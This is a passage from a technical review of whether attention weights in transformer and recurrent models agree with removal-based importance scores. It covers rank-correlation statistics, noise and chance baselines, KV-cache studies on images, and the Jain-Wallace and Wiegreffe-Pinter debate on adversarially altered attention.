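Attention did worse than random choice in every case. At 25% on the 4 by 4 grid, it made each token of the reference answers about 5% less likely than random choice did, while measured utility made each token about 22% more likely. Measured utility can't be used in practice because it requires the later questions and answers, but it shows that a better choice of regions than random was possible. An even better choice may exist, because measured utility scores regions one at a time and ignores how they interact.

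Changing how layers were combined didn't help. With only the last layer, only the last four, or layers weighted by how much attention they gave the image, the correlation stayed between −0.084 and −0.111, and attention still did worse than random choice. These results don't rule out a useful signal in particular heads, which a method such as AT2 might find.

Position explains at least part of the failure. In 152 of the 200 conversations, the region with the most attention was the first one in the cache. When the researchers flipped the images, the attention peak stayed at the same position instead of moving with the content, much like an attention sink. Hiding the regions at these positions improved the later answers.

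One such region can be enough to make the average correlation negative. Suppose attention ranks the least useful of 16 regions first in 76% of conversations, and otherwise orders the regions at random. The average correlation would be about −0.13, further below zero than the measured value. Attention could therefore produce the study's result even if it carried no information, or a little useful information, about the other 15 regions. Recomputing the correlation without the first region would help settle this.

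A second model, Idefics3-8B, gave correlations of −0.576, −0.263 and −0.113 on the 2 by 2, 4 by 4 and 8 by 8 grids. Its attention peaked at one end of the image sequence in 190 of the 200 conversations. However, hiding the whole image improved this model's answers on average, which means that many image regions must have made its answers worse. The result therefore supports the claim that the position problem occurs in more than one model more strongly than it supports the claim that attention picks out the wrong visual evidence.

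Attention may not reflect what a model uses now, and what it uses now may not predict what it will need later. The study's correlations can't separate these two possible mismatches because utility covers only turns 2 to 10. When Chen and colleagues kept only the 12.5% of image tokens with the most attention during the first question, L rose by 0.008 in the first turn but by 0.289 in the tenth, which suggests that the later questions are a major cause of the mismatch. The first increase may also have been small because the cached question tokens had already absorbed image content.

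Averages can understate the problem, because many conversations hardly need the image. Keeping the top 25% of image tokens raised L by 0.159 across all 2,064 conversations, but by 0.417 in the quarter that depended most on the image. In that quarter, the full cache matched the reference answer exactly 53.1% of the time in later turns, compared with 46.0% to 51.4% for five eviction methods, four of which were more sophisticated.

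An image region can also have low later utility because the conversation already contains the same information, as in the redundant pair. In a separate experiment with 80 images, the assistant stated one fact about an image and left another unsaid. The model could then recover the stated fact from the text without the image, and the image became less valuable for questions about that fact in 79 of the 80 cases. The text did not reliably reveal the unsaid fact.

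### Whether removal creates unfamiliar inputs

Removing large groups is more likely than removing a single word to produce inputs unlike the training data. In *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) replaced a random 90% of the pixels in ImageNet photographs with the average colour, and the accuracy of an image classifier fell from 76.68% to 0.5%. A new network trained on photographs altered in the same way reached 63.53%, so most of the information needed for the task was still there, but the original network couldn't use it.

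Hooker and colleagues therefore proposed removing the top-ranked pixels from every training and test image and then training a new network. If accuracy still falls, unfamiliar inputs are less likely to be the cause. But the new network is not the one that produced the ranking, and it can learn to use evidence that the original did not use. It also may not lose accuracy until every copy of a redundant feature is gone. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) also reports a persistent bias related to how blurry the importance maps are. For attention in a large language model, retraining for each ranking would take an enormous amount of computation, and the new model would have different attention weights.

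Hase and colleagues dispute part of the objection. They argue that, for one trained model, the removal undoubtedly caused the change in output. But training never taught the model how to respond to inputs with missing tokens, so its response depends partly on chance factors such as its random starting weights. They therefore include inputs with randomly removed tokens during the original training. This lowered accuracy by 0.7 percentage points on average over six datasets, but raised accuracy on inputs with missing tokens by up to 22.9 points.

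Hase and colleagues searched for the sets of tokens whose removal most reduced a model's confidence. With random search, the reduction was up to 24 points smaller in models trained on incomplete inputs than in ordinary models. Some of the apparent importance of tokens in ordinary models may therefore come from the models' erratic outputs on unfamiliar, incomplete text.

The method of removal also affects the results. Hase and colleagues removed the same random tokens from the inputs of two older text encoders, BERT and RoBERTa, in five ways. The models stayed most accurate when the researchers hid tokens from attention or replaced them with the mask token used in training. Accuracy was up to 4.7 points lower when they deleted tokens than when they hid them, and up to 10.5 points lower when they set token vectors to zero than when they used the mask token. ContextCite deletes sentences, whereas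 Cohen-Wang and colleagues hid tokens from attention when they trained AT2, so top-k drops from the two studies are not directly comparable.

No replacement is neutral for every word. *Challenges and Opportunities in Text Generation Explainability* (2024) points out that removal tests favour words whose meaning is far from that of the replacement token. *ICE* (2026) fills gaps with natural-looking tokens drawn from similar text, but warns that these may preserve some of the removed information, which would make an explanation look less faithful than it is.

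Comparing attention with random removals of the same size helps control for the effect of incomplete inputs, but not for the disruption from removing attention sinks. A ranking that puts sinks first may therefore produce a large top-k drop even if none of the top k items is evidence for the answer. Running the test with and without sinks would show whether this happens.

### Keeping the same expected share of words

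Some newer tests keep each word with a probability equal to its score, set the vectors of the other words to zero, and measure the change in the model's next-word probabilities. This is meant to test the whole list of scores without choosing a cut-off. Huang and Chan found that the design is flawed because a method that assigns higher scores keeps more words and so preserves the output better.

On IMDB reviews with Llama-3.1-8B, attention kept an average of 17 words, while random scores kept 80. Random scores did better than attention in the test of keeping words, 0.132 against 0.052.

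Their correction raises every score to a power α, chosen so that the average equals a target share π:

(1/m) Σᵢ sᵢ^α = π

where m is the number of words and sᵢ is the score of word i. For example, scores of 0.9, 0.4 and 0.1 have an average of 0.47. To keep 60% of the words on average, α must be about 0.57, which changes the scores to 0.94, 0.59 and 0.27. The order stays the same, and every method now keeps the same expected number of words.

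Huang and Chan measure the change in the output with the Hellinger distance:

H(p, q) = √(½ Σₖ (√pₖ − √qₖ)²)

Let H₀ be the distance between the original output and the output when every word's vector is zero. The two test scores are:

- keeping high-scoring words: max(0, H₀ − H) / H₀
- removing high-scoring words: H / H₀

They calculate both for values of π from 0.05 to 0.95 and report the area under each curve. Higher is better in both tests.

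With this correction, attention beat random scores at keeping words. Its average scores over five datasets were 0.49 and 0.46 in the two smaller models, compared with 0.43 and 0.37 for random scores. In Llama-3.1-70B, attention had the highest average of the eight methods tested, 0.62, compared with 0.51 for random scores.

When words were removed, attention did about as well as random scores in the smaller models (0.77 against 0.78, and 0.51 against 0.50) and better in the 70-billion-parameter model (0.42 against 0.38). The tie between 0.77 and 0.78 is due to one dataset, BoolQ, on which attention got 1.57 and random scores got 1.89. Without BoolQ, attention would average 0.57 and random scores 0.50.

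A removal score above 1 means that erasing part of the input changed the output more than erasing all of it. Loss of information doesn't easily explain this, which suggests that the model was reacting to unfamiliar input. Huang and Chan acknowledge that inputs with zeroed vectors may still differ from natural text. They also found that most methods beat random scores only when π was above about 0.5. Either the models need a lot of context before any ranking can help, or the methods put the most important words in the wrong order, and the tests don't show which.

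## Chance levels, noise and the agreement that can be expected

The obvious baseline for a removal test is to remove items at random. The baseline for a correlation depends on the number of items and examples. Noise in the scores can keep a correlation low even when attention is a good guide to importance.

### How far chance can move a correlation

If attention and importance rank n items independently, Spearman's rho averages zero and has a standard deviation of

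1 / √(n − 1)

*Spearman coefficient of rank correlation*, in the Encyclopedia of Mathematics, gives a roughly normal distribution for rho when there are more than 10 items, so about 95% of chance values lie within 1.96 standard deviations of zero. With 17 items, the standard deviation is 0.25, and rho has to exceed 0.49 to be significant at the usual 5% level. The threshold falls to about 0.06 with 1,001 items.

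A list of four items has only 24 possible orderings, so a perfect match or a perfect reversal arises by chance one time in 12. No result from four items can therefore be significant at the 5% level in a two-sided test. Removing the sink from the five-item example left four items and a rho of 0.80, but 4 of the 24 orderings give a rho at least that high.

Kendall's tau has a smaller standard deviation under chance, √(2(2n + 5) / (9n(n − 1))). The table gives the smallest significant tau, calculated from this standard deviation, for a text of average length in each of four of Jain and Wallace's datasets.

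| Dataset | Average length (tokens) | Smallest significant tau | Average tau, attention and leave-one-out | Texts with a significant tau |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | 14 | 0.39 | 0.43–0.44 | 59–61% |
| SST | 19 | 0.33 | 0.33–0.34 | 47% |
| IMDB | 179 | 0.10 | 0.30–0.31 | 98–99% |
| CNN | 761 | 0.05 | 0.16 | 95% |

On SST, the average tau is almost the same as the significance threshold, so about half of the sentences fall on each side of it. The CNN average is half the SST average but more than three times the CNN threshold. A tau of 0.30 would not be significant in a typical SNLI sentence, while a tau of 0.06 would be significant in a typical CNN article.

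Averaging rho over many short texts reduces the variation due to chance. For m examples of n items each, the average has a chance standard deviation of 1/√(m(n − 1)), which is about 0.01 for 500 sentences of 19 words.

All of these formulas assume that every ordering is equally likely under chance. That is doubtful for tokens in a text, because neighbouring tokens often have similar scores and both lists can drift from beginning to end. MathWorld's *Spearman Rank Correlation Coefficient* describes an extreme case, analysed by Xie and Zhu in November 2026, of two unrelated random walks, in which each value is the previous one plus a random step. As the walks get longer, the variance of rho approaches 0.222 (a standard deviation of 0.47) rather than zero, and the usual test becomes almost certain to give a false positive.

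Token scores probably drift much less than random walks, but a significance test may still overstate the significance of a small correlation in a long text. A safer baseline is the correlation between the attention scores of one text and the importance scores of another text of the same length. For example, if both lists tend to be high near the beginning, this baseline will also be above zero.

### Correlation within examples and across them

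A researcher with many texts can calculate a correlation within each one and average the results, or pool all the items into one list and calculate a single correlation. Pooling texts of different lengths can create agreement that exists in no single text. Suppose half of the pooled items come from short texts and half from long ones, and every item from a short text has a higher attention score and a larger removal effect than any item from a long text. Even if the attention ranking within every text is random, the pooled rho is 0.75.

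Combining the data can also hide a relationship. In *Repeated Measures Correlation*, Bakdash and Marusich (2017) invented data for ten people with five pairs of measurements each. The correlation was 0.96 within people but only 0.13 between their averages. Averaging would be even less useful for attention, because the weights on a text of n tokens sum to one and so always average 1/n, which depends only on the text's length.

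Bakdash and Marusich recommend fitting a line for each person, with the same slope for everyone but different intercepts. This gives the same result as subtracting each person's averages from both measurements and then calculating Pearson's r. Applied to attention, with texts in place of people, the method would remove differences between texts and test whether the items highlighted in a heat map matter more than the others in the same text. A low value could mean that the relationship is weak in every text, that it is strong in some and reversed in others, or that the scores vary too little to reveal it. Bakdash and Marusich therefore advise plotting the data.

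### Resampling whole examples

Items from the same example are not independent, so even 1,000 tokens from one document are weak evidence about the next document. A bootstrap that resamples whole examples allows for this:

1. Calculate the correlation within each of the m examples.
2. Draw m examples at random with replacement, so that some appear twice and others not at all.
3. Average the correlations of the drawn examples.
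4. Repeat this thousands of times, and take the range that contains the middle 95% of the averages.

Resampling single items rather than whole examples usually makes the uncertainty range too narrow, and the difference can be large when there are few examples. Kolawole and Smith's AIME result was so imprecise because it came from few examples, even though each solution had many tokens.

The bootstrap estimates only how much the correlation would vary with a different choice of examples. It doesn't account for variation from retraining the model or removing items in another way.

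### How noise lowers a correlation

Random error in either list pulls a correlation towards zero. The size of this effect, known as attenuation, depends on the reliability of each score, which is the share of its variation that would remain if the researcher measured it again:

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of attention × reliability of importance)

Suppose the true correlation is 0.60, the attention scores have a reliability of 0.90 and the importance scores have a reliability of 0.40. The observed correlation will be about 0.36, which is the true correlation multiplied by the square root of the product of the two reliabilities (0.60 × √(0.90 × 0.40)). Even a perfect underlying relationship would give only 0.60. Dividing the observed correlation by 0.60 recovers the true one, but this correction assumes that the errors in the two lists are unrelated, and it becomes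 unstable when either reliability is close to zero. It is exact for Pearson's r and only approximate for rank correlations.

A researcher can estimate reliability by measuring the same items twice and correlating the results. For sampled Shapley values, this could mean using two separate sets of random orders. If the two sets of values correlate at r, their average has a reliability of 2r/(1 + r). For example, a correlation of 0.40 gives a reliability of 0.57.

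The noise in a leave-one-out score comes from choices that a researcher regards as incidental, such as the exact wording of the prompt or the token that replaces a removed word. Running the same model twice on the same text gives the same score, apart from rounding, so the score's reliability depends on which of these choices the researcher varies.

A coding error can reduce agreement to near chance. *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?* (2026) compared two versions of an experiment that nominally removed the same individual attention heads from GPT-2 small. One version was incorrect because it intervened at the wrong point in the layer. The two sets of head scores had a rho of 0.11, and their top fives had no heads in common. GPT-2 small has 144 heads, so chance alone gives rho a standard deviation of about 0.08. The incorrect scores therefore agreed with the correct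 ones little better than a random ranking would.

The same paper also shows how a coarse measure of the output can hide differences between items. GPT-2 small got none of 200 arithmetic problems right, so no removal could lower its accuracy. Scoring importance by accuracy would therefore make every removal look harmless, even if it lowered the log-probability of the correct answer.

Noise can also make results look better than they are when researchers count successes instead of calculating correlations. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) scored how well written descriptions predicted the behaviour of single model parameters. In ordinary dense models, a few percent passed a test on one sample of text, but almost none still passed on repeated samples. In models trained to use few parameters, a considerable share still passed. The equivalent mistake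 with attention would be to count the texts in which the attention weights and importance scores happened to rank the same item first.

### Sixteen regions in 72 images

*Pixel Decodability Is Not a Compression Signal* (Zhou, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) deals with most of these problems. It tests whether the parts of an image that can be reconstructed from a model's KV cache are also the parts the model needs to answer a question. The study included attention partly to check that its method could detect a relationship at all.

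They tested Gemma-4-12B, which takes in pixels directly, and InternVL3.5-8B, which has a separate image encoder. The questions came from TextVQA and required reading text in photographs. The researchers divided each image into a 4 by 4 grid and gave each of the 16 regions three scores:

- Attention is the weight from the question's tokens to the region, averaged over heads and three layers and summed over the region's tokens.
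- The removal effect is the drop in the log-probability of the correct answer when the model can't attend to the region's cached entries. It is a utility.
- Retention is how well a separately trained decoder can reconstruct the region's pixels from the cache.

The researchers calculated correlations from ranks within each image and resampled whole images 10,000 times. They used 48 images to fix the direction of the effect they expected for retention before looking at the main results, which come from 72 other images.

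Texture and position could create a misleading correlation between attention and removal effects. Text tends to have many sharp edges, and the subject of a photograph is often near the centre, so both measures might follow these features without being directly related. Zhou and colleagues therefore adjusted some of the correlations by predicting the ranks within each image from texture and position, then correlating what was left over. The adjustments differ between rows of the table. The brackets contain 95% intervals.

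| Scores compared | Adjusted for | Gemma | InternVL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention and removal effect | Texture, position | 0.113 (0.044 to 0.182) | 0.120 (0.053 to 0.183) |
| Retention and removal effect | Attention, texture, position | −0.009 (−0.076 to 0.057) | −0.052 (−0.113 to 0.010) |
| Retention and attention | Nothing | −0.068 (−0.130 to −0.007) | −0.088 (−0.156 to −0.017) |
| Edge texture and removal effect | Nothing | 0.005 (−0.058 to 0.072) | 0.039 (−0.017 to 0.094) |

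Attention had a weak but clearly positive correlation with the removal effect in both models. If the two were unrelated, the average rho over 72 images of 16 regions would have a standard deviation of about 0.03, or slightly more after the adjustments. In a separate comparison without adjustments, the correlations were 0.09 and 0.13, so texture and position explain little of the result. Region size could also confound the result for Gemma, because its regions vary in how many tokens they contain, and a larger region can have both more attention and a larger removal effect. However, InternVL's regions are all the same size, and its correlation was no lower.

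The removal effects may have limited reliability. When the two models answered the same questions about the same images, their removal effects correlated at only 0.12, with an interval from 0.05 to 0.20. Zhou and colleagues take this as an indication of the ceiling for any correlation with these scores. But if 0.12 is the reliability, the ceiling under the attenuation formula is its square root, about 0.35. The observed correlation of 0.11 to 0.12 between attention and the removal effects would then correspond to a true correlation of about 0.33.

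Even that figure is very uncertain, because the ceiling could be anywhere from 0.22 to 0.45 given the interval for the agreement between models. The two models may also rely on different regions, in which case their disagreement is not noise and the correction is too large. The retention scores are much more reliable, at 0.84 and 0.89 between two versions of the decoder, so noise in those scores can't explain why retention did not predict the removal effect.

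Other evidence indicates that the removal effects contain a real signal. In the 52 images where the researchers could locate the answer's text, a region containing it had a larger removal effect than a region without it 79% of the time in Gemma and 77% in InternVL. On a slightly larger set of images, attention ranked answer regions above others 73% of the time in Gemma and 80% in InternVL.

Attention could produce a correlation close to the observed one just by usually finding the one region that holds the answer. Suppose only that region matters, attention ranks it above 73% to 80% of the other 15 regions, and those 15 are in random order in both lists. The expected rho is then only 0.08 to 0.11.

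Results from removing groups of regions support this more favourable reading. When Zhou and colleagues removed the eight regions with the least attention, the log-probability of the correct answer fell by 0.68 in Gemma and 0.83 in InternVL, compared with 3.04 and 3.53 when they removed eight random regions. In the VisDial study by Chen and colleagues, choosing regions by attention did worse than choosing at random, but that study used attention from one question to predict which regions later questions would need.

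Attention may still reflect where the text is more than what a particular question requires. For 34 images with two questions each, the researchers compared the quarter of image tokens that received the most attention. The overlap between the two questions, measured as shared tokens divided by all tokens selected for either question, was 0.87 in Gemma and 0.74 in InternVL. Random selections would give 0.14. Yet the two questions had different answers in 88% of these images.

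The correlation between attention and removal was 0.109 for the first questions and 0.029 for the second questions about the same images. Zhou and colleagues attribute the lower correlation to questions on which the human annotators disagreed, since the correlation was 0.101 where the annotators' agreement was high. A simpler possibility is that the gap arose by chance. With 34 images, each average would have a standard deviation of about 0.04 by chance alone, so a gap of 0.08 is not surprising.

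### Whether importance methods agree with one another

A tau of 0.17 between attention and importance scores looks worse if importance methods usually agree closely with one another. Neely and colleagues measured that agreement in 2021 for five methods: LIME, integrated gradients, DeepLIFT and two approximations of Shapley values, Grad-SHAP and Deep-SHAP. DeepLIFT compares each unit's activity with its activity on a reference input. Grad-SHAP builds on integrated gradients and Deep-SHAP builds on DeepLIFT, so the averages of pairwise agreement leave out those two pairs. The researchers scored 500 texts from each of five datasets, using a recurrent network and DistilBERT. For DistilBERT, they used rollout to combine attention across layers.

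In 2022, Neely and colleagues repeated the comparison with a different LIME set-up. The 2022 averages in the table cover the same pairs of methods as the 2021 averages.

| Model | Methods with one another, 2021 | Methods with attention, 2021 | Methods with one another, 2022 | Methods with attention, 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recurrent network | 0.35 | 0.18 | 0.40 | 0.18 |
| DistilBERT | 0.09 | 0.16 | 0.11 | 0.17 |
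| Both | 0.22 | 0.17 | 0.26 | 0.17 |

On the recurrent network, attention agreed with the importance methods about half as well as those methods agreed with one another. On DistilBERT, attention agreed with the methods better than they agreed with one another, so its low correlations with them are weak evidence against attention as a measure of importance.

Noise explains some of the disagreement. In 2021, the researchers fitted LIME's linear model to only 250 random removals per text. The IMDB film reviews had up to 240 tokens, so the model sometimes had almost as many coefficients as data points. With 1,000 removals in 2022, the tau between LIME and integrated gradients on the recurrent network rose from 0.25 to 0.65 for IMDB but fell from 0.62 to 0.50 for the much shorter SST sentences, so the number of removals was probably not the only relevant change. On DistilBERT, agreement remained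 low even with more removals.

### The case against rank agreement as a test

Neely and colleagues concluded in 2022 that researchers should stop evaluating attention by its rank correlation with importance methods, for three reasons. First, if the importance methods don't agree with one another, it is hard to justify requiring attention to agree with them. Second, heat maps that look alike can have uncorrelated rankings, as in the film-review sentence where most methods highlighted "technically". Third, the test assumes one ideal ranking, when several may be equally valid. If two words contradict each other, for instance, it is unclear which should rank higher.

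The 2021 paper presents the last point as a choice between two assumptions. If one ideal ranking exists, and methods are better the more closely they match it, then at most one of the tested methods can be good. If many rankings are valid, low agreement is little evidence of the quality of any of them. Neely and colleagues recommend trying several methods and having people check whether the explanations fit their intuition for the task. This may help users choose a display, but it tests plausibility rather than faithfulness.

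Sarpong and Commey explain the disagreement differently. An importance method depends on choices such as what it means for an item to be absent and which reference input to use. Methods that make different choices compute different quantities, "so it would be strange if they agreed". Disagreement is informative about the model only to the extent that the methods share these choices. They propose four steps for investigating it:

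1. Check that both methods score the same output and the same kind of item.
2. Compare their definitions of absence and their reference inputs.
3. Measure each method's approximation error against a version with a larger computing budget.
4. Report a substantive disagreement only if everything in the first three steps matches.

Some results support the idea that methods agree more when they define importance in similar ways. Krishna and colleagues found a rank correlation of 0.90 between LIME and KernelSHAP, which both removed the same regions of images. They found a correlation of 0.001 across single pixels between integrated gradients and SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of the input. Because one comparison used regions and the other used single pixels, they don't isolate the effect of using similar definitions.

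Different definitions can't fully explain the low agreement, because Grad-SHAP and Deep-SHAP both approximate Shapley values, yet their tau on DistilBERT was between 0.04 and 0.18. This looks more like approximation error. Sarpong and Commey point out that a proof of near-equivalence between DeepLIFT and integrated gradients does not automatically extend to transformers. Consistent with this, the two methods had a tau of 0.73 on IMDB and 0.87 on SST with the recurrent network, but 0.14 and 0.05 with DistilBERT.

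Neither argument rules out comparing attention with removal effects. None of the five methods in the Neely studies was leave-one-out. A researcher can test whether attention predicts leave-one-out scores without assuming that those scores are the only valid form of importance. Attention cannot pass the four-step check, because it has no target output or reference input of its own. The comparison is better understood as a test of prediction, and its result applies only to the quantity being predicted.

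That makes it important to report exactly what the quantity is. Sarpong and Commey offer a checklist of ten items for studies that use importance scores:

| Part of the study | What to report |
|---|---|
| The question | The model and the output being scored; the items and any clipping or normalisation; the reference input |
| The method | The definition of absence; the path or sampling design; the mathematical properties the method satisfies; the number of samples, random seeds and uncertainty |
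| The evidence | Whether scores change when the model's parameters or training labels are randomised; a measure of faithfulness or stability; known failures that may apply |

The checklist was written for importance methods, so a study of attention also has to state how it combined heads and layers. The checklist also has no specific item for a chance level, or for whether a correlation was calculated within examples or across them. In the example of short and long texts, rho is either zero or 0.75 depending only on which of those two calculations is used.

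## What high or low agreement shows about a model's reliance on its inputs

Researchers usually compare attention weights with importance scores to find out whether a model relied on the items it attended to. The comparison alone isn't enough to show this, because the weights and scores can agree for reasons unrelated to reliance and can disagree even when the model relied on exactly the items with the most attention.

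### Three claims about reliance

People cite high agreement in support of three different claims:

- Attention predicts removal effects: items with higher attention scores change the output more when a researcher removes them.
- Attention causes the output: the model would have given a different output if its attention weights had been different.
- Attention explains the output to a person: someone who sees the scores understands better why the model gave that output.

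Agreement on new examples is direct evidence only that attention weights predict the effect of removing a word. A redundant head's weights, for example, can predict this effect without causing the output. Researchers have to change the weights to test whether they cause the output, and they need human participants, as well as evidence that the importance scores are faithful, to test whether attention explains it.

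*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) defines scores as faithful with respect to a given set of interventions if they predict the effects of those interventions within a stated tolerance and training has prepared the model for the altered inputs or internal states. The paper calls the second condition validity. The same attention scores could therefore be faithful for hiding tokens but not for deleting them.

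### Other explanations for low agreement

How much a low correlation shows depends on how often it would occur even if attention tracked importance. Suppose a researcher thinks there is a 50% chance that attention tracks importance in some model. Suppose also that low agreement would occur 90% of the time if attention doesn't track importance, and 40% of the time if it does, with the 40% due to duplicates, attention sinks and similar problems. A low result then reduces the probability that attention tracks importance from 50% to only 31%. If better checks cut the 40% to 10%, the same result reduces that probability to 10%.

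| Possible cause | Check | Result that points to this cause |
|---|---|---|
| Redundant items | Remove the suspected duplicates together | The joint effect is much larger than the sum of the separate effects |
| Uninformative heads in the average | Fit a coefficient for each head on some examples and test on others | Agreement rises on the new examples |
| Attention sinks | Leave out sinks by a rule chosen in advance | Agreement rises among the remaining items |
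| Noisy importance scores | Repeat the removals with other samples or replacement tokens | The two sets of importance scores agree poorly with each other |
| A different target | Score the model's own answer instead of the correct one | Agreement rises |
| A different time horizon | Score the output generated when the attention was measured | Agreement rises |

Several low agreement results from earlier sections have at least one of these explanations. Yu and Ha measured utility rather than influence, the study of conversations about photographs compared attention during one question with importance for later questions, and the removal effects in *Pixel Decodability Is Not a Compression Signal* may have been noisy.

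If agreement stays low after all six checks, the mismatch is probably real. Comparing attention with value-weighted attention or contribution weights may then show whether the mismatch arises because attention weights leave out the value vectors. Running six checks gives a researcher six chances to find a higher correlation by luck, so the researcher needs to confirm any improvement on new examples.

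### Other explanations for high agreement

A passage's position can raise both its attention weight and its importance score. If a model attends most to the first passage and also relies on it most, the agreement is real, but position alone might predict the effects of removing passages just as well. Shuffling the passages and rerunning the model helps separate the predictive value of attention from that of position. Attention adds information beyond position if it predicts which passages matter among those that have occupied the same position.

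Agreement may also be high because the examples are very easy. When one word decides the answer, almost any method will find it. Jain and Wallace suggest that this is why attention agreed better with importance scores in tweets that report drug side effects, where a few words determine the answer. Kendall's tau with leave-one-out scores was 0.40 for those tweets and 0.29 for the others. They suggest the same explanation for hospital notes about diabetes, but there tau was lower for the positive class (0.38 against 0.44). A useful check is to compare attention with a trivial rule, such as choosing the passage that shares the most words with the question, and then measure agreement on the examples where the rule fails.

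When a method fits a coefficient to each attention head, as AT2 from Cohen-Wang and colleagues does, the weighted attention can match the importance scores by chance. A researcher can check for this by testing on new examples, and also by shuffling the importance scores within each text and repeating the fitting. If agreement on the training examples is nearly as high after shuffling, the fitting produced most of the original agreement.

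Training can also reward agreement directly. Bibal and colleagues describe a translation model that Moradi and colleagues (2021) trained with a penalty for unfaithful attention. The penalty is based on what happens when the largest weight is set to zero, or when the weights are made uniform or shuffled. Such a model should do well on the same three tests, so doing well on them doesn't show whether its attention predicts anything else. Deleting source words would be a more independent check. Good results would suggest that training had changed what the model relies on, not just taught it to pass the tests.

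### Jain and Wallace's altered attention weights

In their second experiment, Jain and Wallace replaced the attention weights of trained models and measured how much the predictions changed. They left each word's vector and the output layer unchanged. For each text, they shuffled the weights among the words 100 times and recorded the median total variation distance between the old and new predictions. For many texts, the median change was small, even when one word had received most of the attention.

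They also searched for weights as different as possible from the originals that gave almost the same prediction, allowing the output to change by at most 0.01 in classification tasks and 0.05 in question answering. For many texts, the search found weights whose Jensen-Shannon divergence from the originals was close to the maximum of 0.69. In one negative film review, the original attention highlighted "waste" and the alternative highlighted "was", but the model gave the review a score of 0.01 both times. Shuffling the attention weights changed that score by a median of 0.006.

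The main exception was diabetes. When the model predicted that a patient had the disease, changing the attention weights often changed the prediction. Jain and Wallace think this is because a few words in the notes are strong evidence of diabetes, and the model needs to attend to them.

A two-class model shows why alternative attention weights are so easy to find. Its prediction is σ(Σᵢ aᵢzᵢ), where aᵢ is the attention weight on word i, zᵢ is the score the output layer gives to that word's vector, and σ converts the total into a probability. Any attention weights that give the same weighted average of the scores produce the same prediction. For example, if three words have scores of 3, 3 and −1, moving weight from the first word to the second doesn't change the prediction.

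| Attention weights | Prediction | Prediction after removing word 1 and renormalising |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8, 0.1, 0.1 | 0.93 | 0.73 |
| 0.1, 0.8, 0.1 | 0.93 | 0.93 |

Both sets of weights give a prediction of 0.93, but word 1 matters much more under the first set. A heat map highlighting word 1 would be accurate for a model that used the first set. Finding a second set that gives the same prediction therefore doesn't show that the first set misrepresents what the model relied on.

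Shuffling the attention weights is more informative than searching for a single alternative set of weights. If most shuffles leave the prediction almost unchanged, the weights had little effect on that prediction, given the word vectors. This is likely when a recurrent network has spread the same evidence across many vectors.

### Wiegreffe and Pinter's reply

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, found the correlation experiment convincing but objected to the second. A trained model computes its attention weights with parameters learned jointly with the rest of the network. Replacing the weights by hand, separately for each text, breaks that link and gives the search enormous freedom. Under the 2026 definition, the intervention fails the validity condition because the model was not trained with such weights. Jain and Wallace had acknowledged that the model's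 own attention layer might be unlikely to produce the alternative weights.

Wiegreffe and Pinter proposed four tests and ran them on two-class tasks with the same kind of recurrent network. For the first, they trained a network with uniform attention, so every word had the same weight. The table compares its F1 score with the ordinary network's. F1 balances missed cases against false alarms and has a maximum of 1.

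| Dataset | Learned attention | Uniform attention |
|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 0.775 | 0.706 |
| Anemia | 0.938 | 0.899 |
| IMDB | 0.902 | 0.879 |
| SST | 0.831 | 0.822 |
| AG News | 0.964 | 0.960 |
| 20 Newsgroups | 0.942 | 0.934 |

Learned attention barely helped on the two news datasets, 20 Newsgroups and AG News, so "Attention is not not Explanation" dropped both as unsuitable for the debate and kept SST as a borderline case. The small benefit may explain why attention agreed so poorly with leave-one-out scores on 20 Newsgroups. But the benefit was also small on AG News, where the average tau was 0.32 to 0.35, about the same as for SST. The test shows that a network can learn the task without learned attention, but it doesn't show that the ordinary network did not rely on its attention weights.

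Next, they trained eight networks from different random starting points to see how much attention normally varies. Attention was surprisingly stable on SST. It varied a great deal for diabetes notes that the model classified as negative, so the very different weights that Jain and Wallace found for those notes are less remarkable.

For the diagnostic test, Wiegreffe and Pinter trained a simpler network that processes each word without its context and combines the results using fixed weights. They compared uniform weights, weights the simpler network learned itself, attention weights from the recurrent network, and attention weights from an adversarial network described below.

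| Source of the weights | Diabetes | Anemia | SST | IMDB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
| Learned by the simple network | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
| Recurrent network | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
| Adversarial network | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

The simple network did better with the recurrent network's weights than with uniform weights or weights it learned itself on all four datasets, though by less than 0.01 on SST. The recurrent network's weights therefore contain information about which words matter for the task. The recurrent network read each whole text before setting the weights, so they may also carry information about context that the simple network couldn't get by itself. These results don't show that the weights caused the recurrent network's own predictions.

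For the last test, they trained a complete network to imitate the original predictions with different attention. Its loss was

TVD(new prediction, original prediction) − λ · KL(new attention ‖ original attention)

where a larger λ puts more pressure on the attention to differ. Unlike a separate search for each text, this requires one set of parameters to work for all of them. The adversarial networks succeeded to a considerable degree. On IMDB, one had an F1 score of 0.906 and changed the predictions by an average of 0.014, while its attention differed from the original by an average Jensen-Shannon divergence of 0.405. On SST, attention could change almost without limit at no further cost to the predictions. Wiegreffe and Pinter conclude that attention is easy to manipulate on most of these datasets, but that the earlier experiment considerably exaggerated how easy.

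The simple network performed poorly with the adversarial weights, except on anemia. On SST and IMDB, it did worse with them than with uniform weights. The diabetes result is harder to interpret because the adversarial network used for this test was itself a worse classifier, with an F1 score of 0.690.

### What the 2019 evidence establishes

An adversarial network is a different model from the original, so its attention could accurately reflect its own computation. Wen and colleagues found some support for this, since attention after similar adversarial training still tended to favour vectors that carried more information about the new model's output. Comparing each adversarial network's attention with its own leave-one-out scores would be a more direct test. If attention agreed with those scores in both the original and the adversarial network, the two models could make nearly the same predictions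 while relying on different words, and both heat maps would be accurate.

Wiegreffe and Pinter also reject the requirement that an explanation be the only one possible, writing that attention provides "an explanation; not the explanation". This is a good reply if the purpose is to give a plausible reason for a prediction. They accept that alternative explanations matter if the purpose is to understand exactly how a model connects inputs to outputs, because attention alone would not determine that connection.

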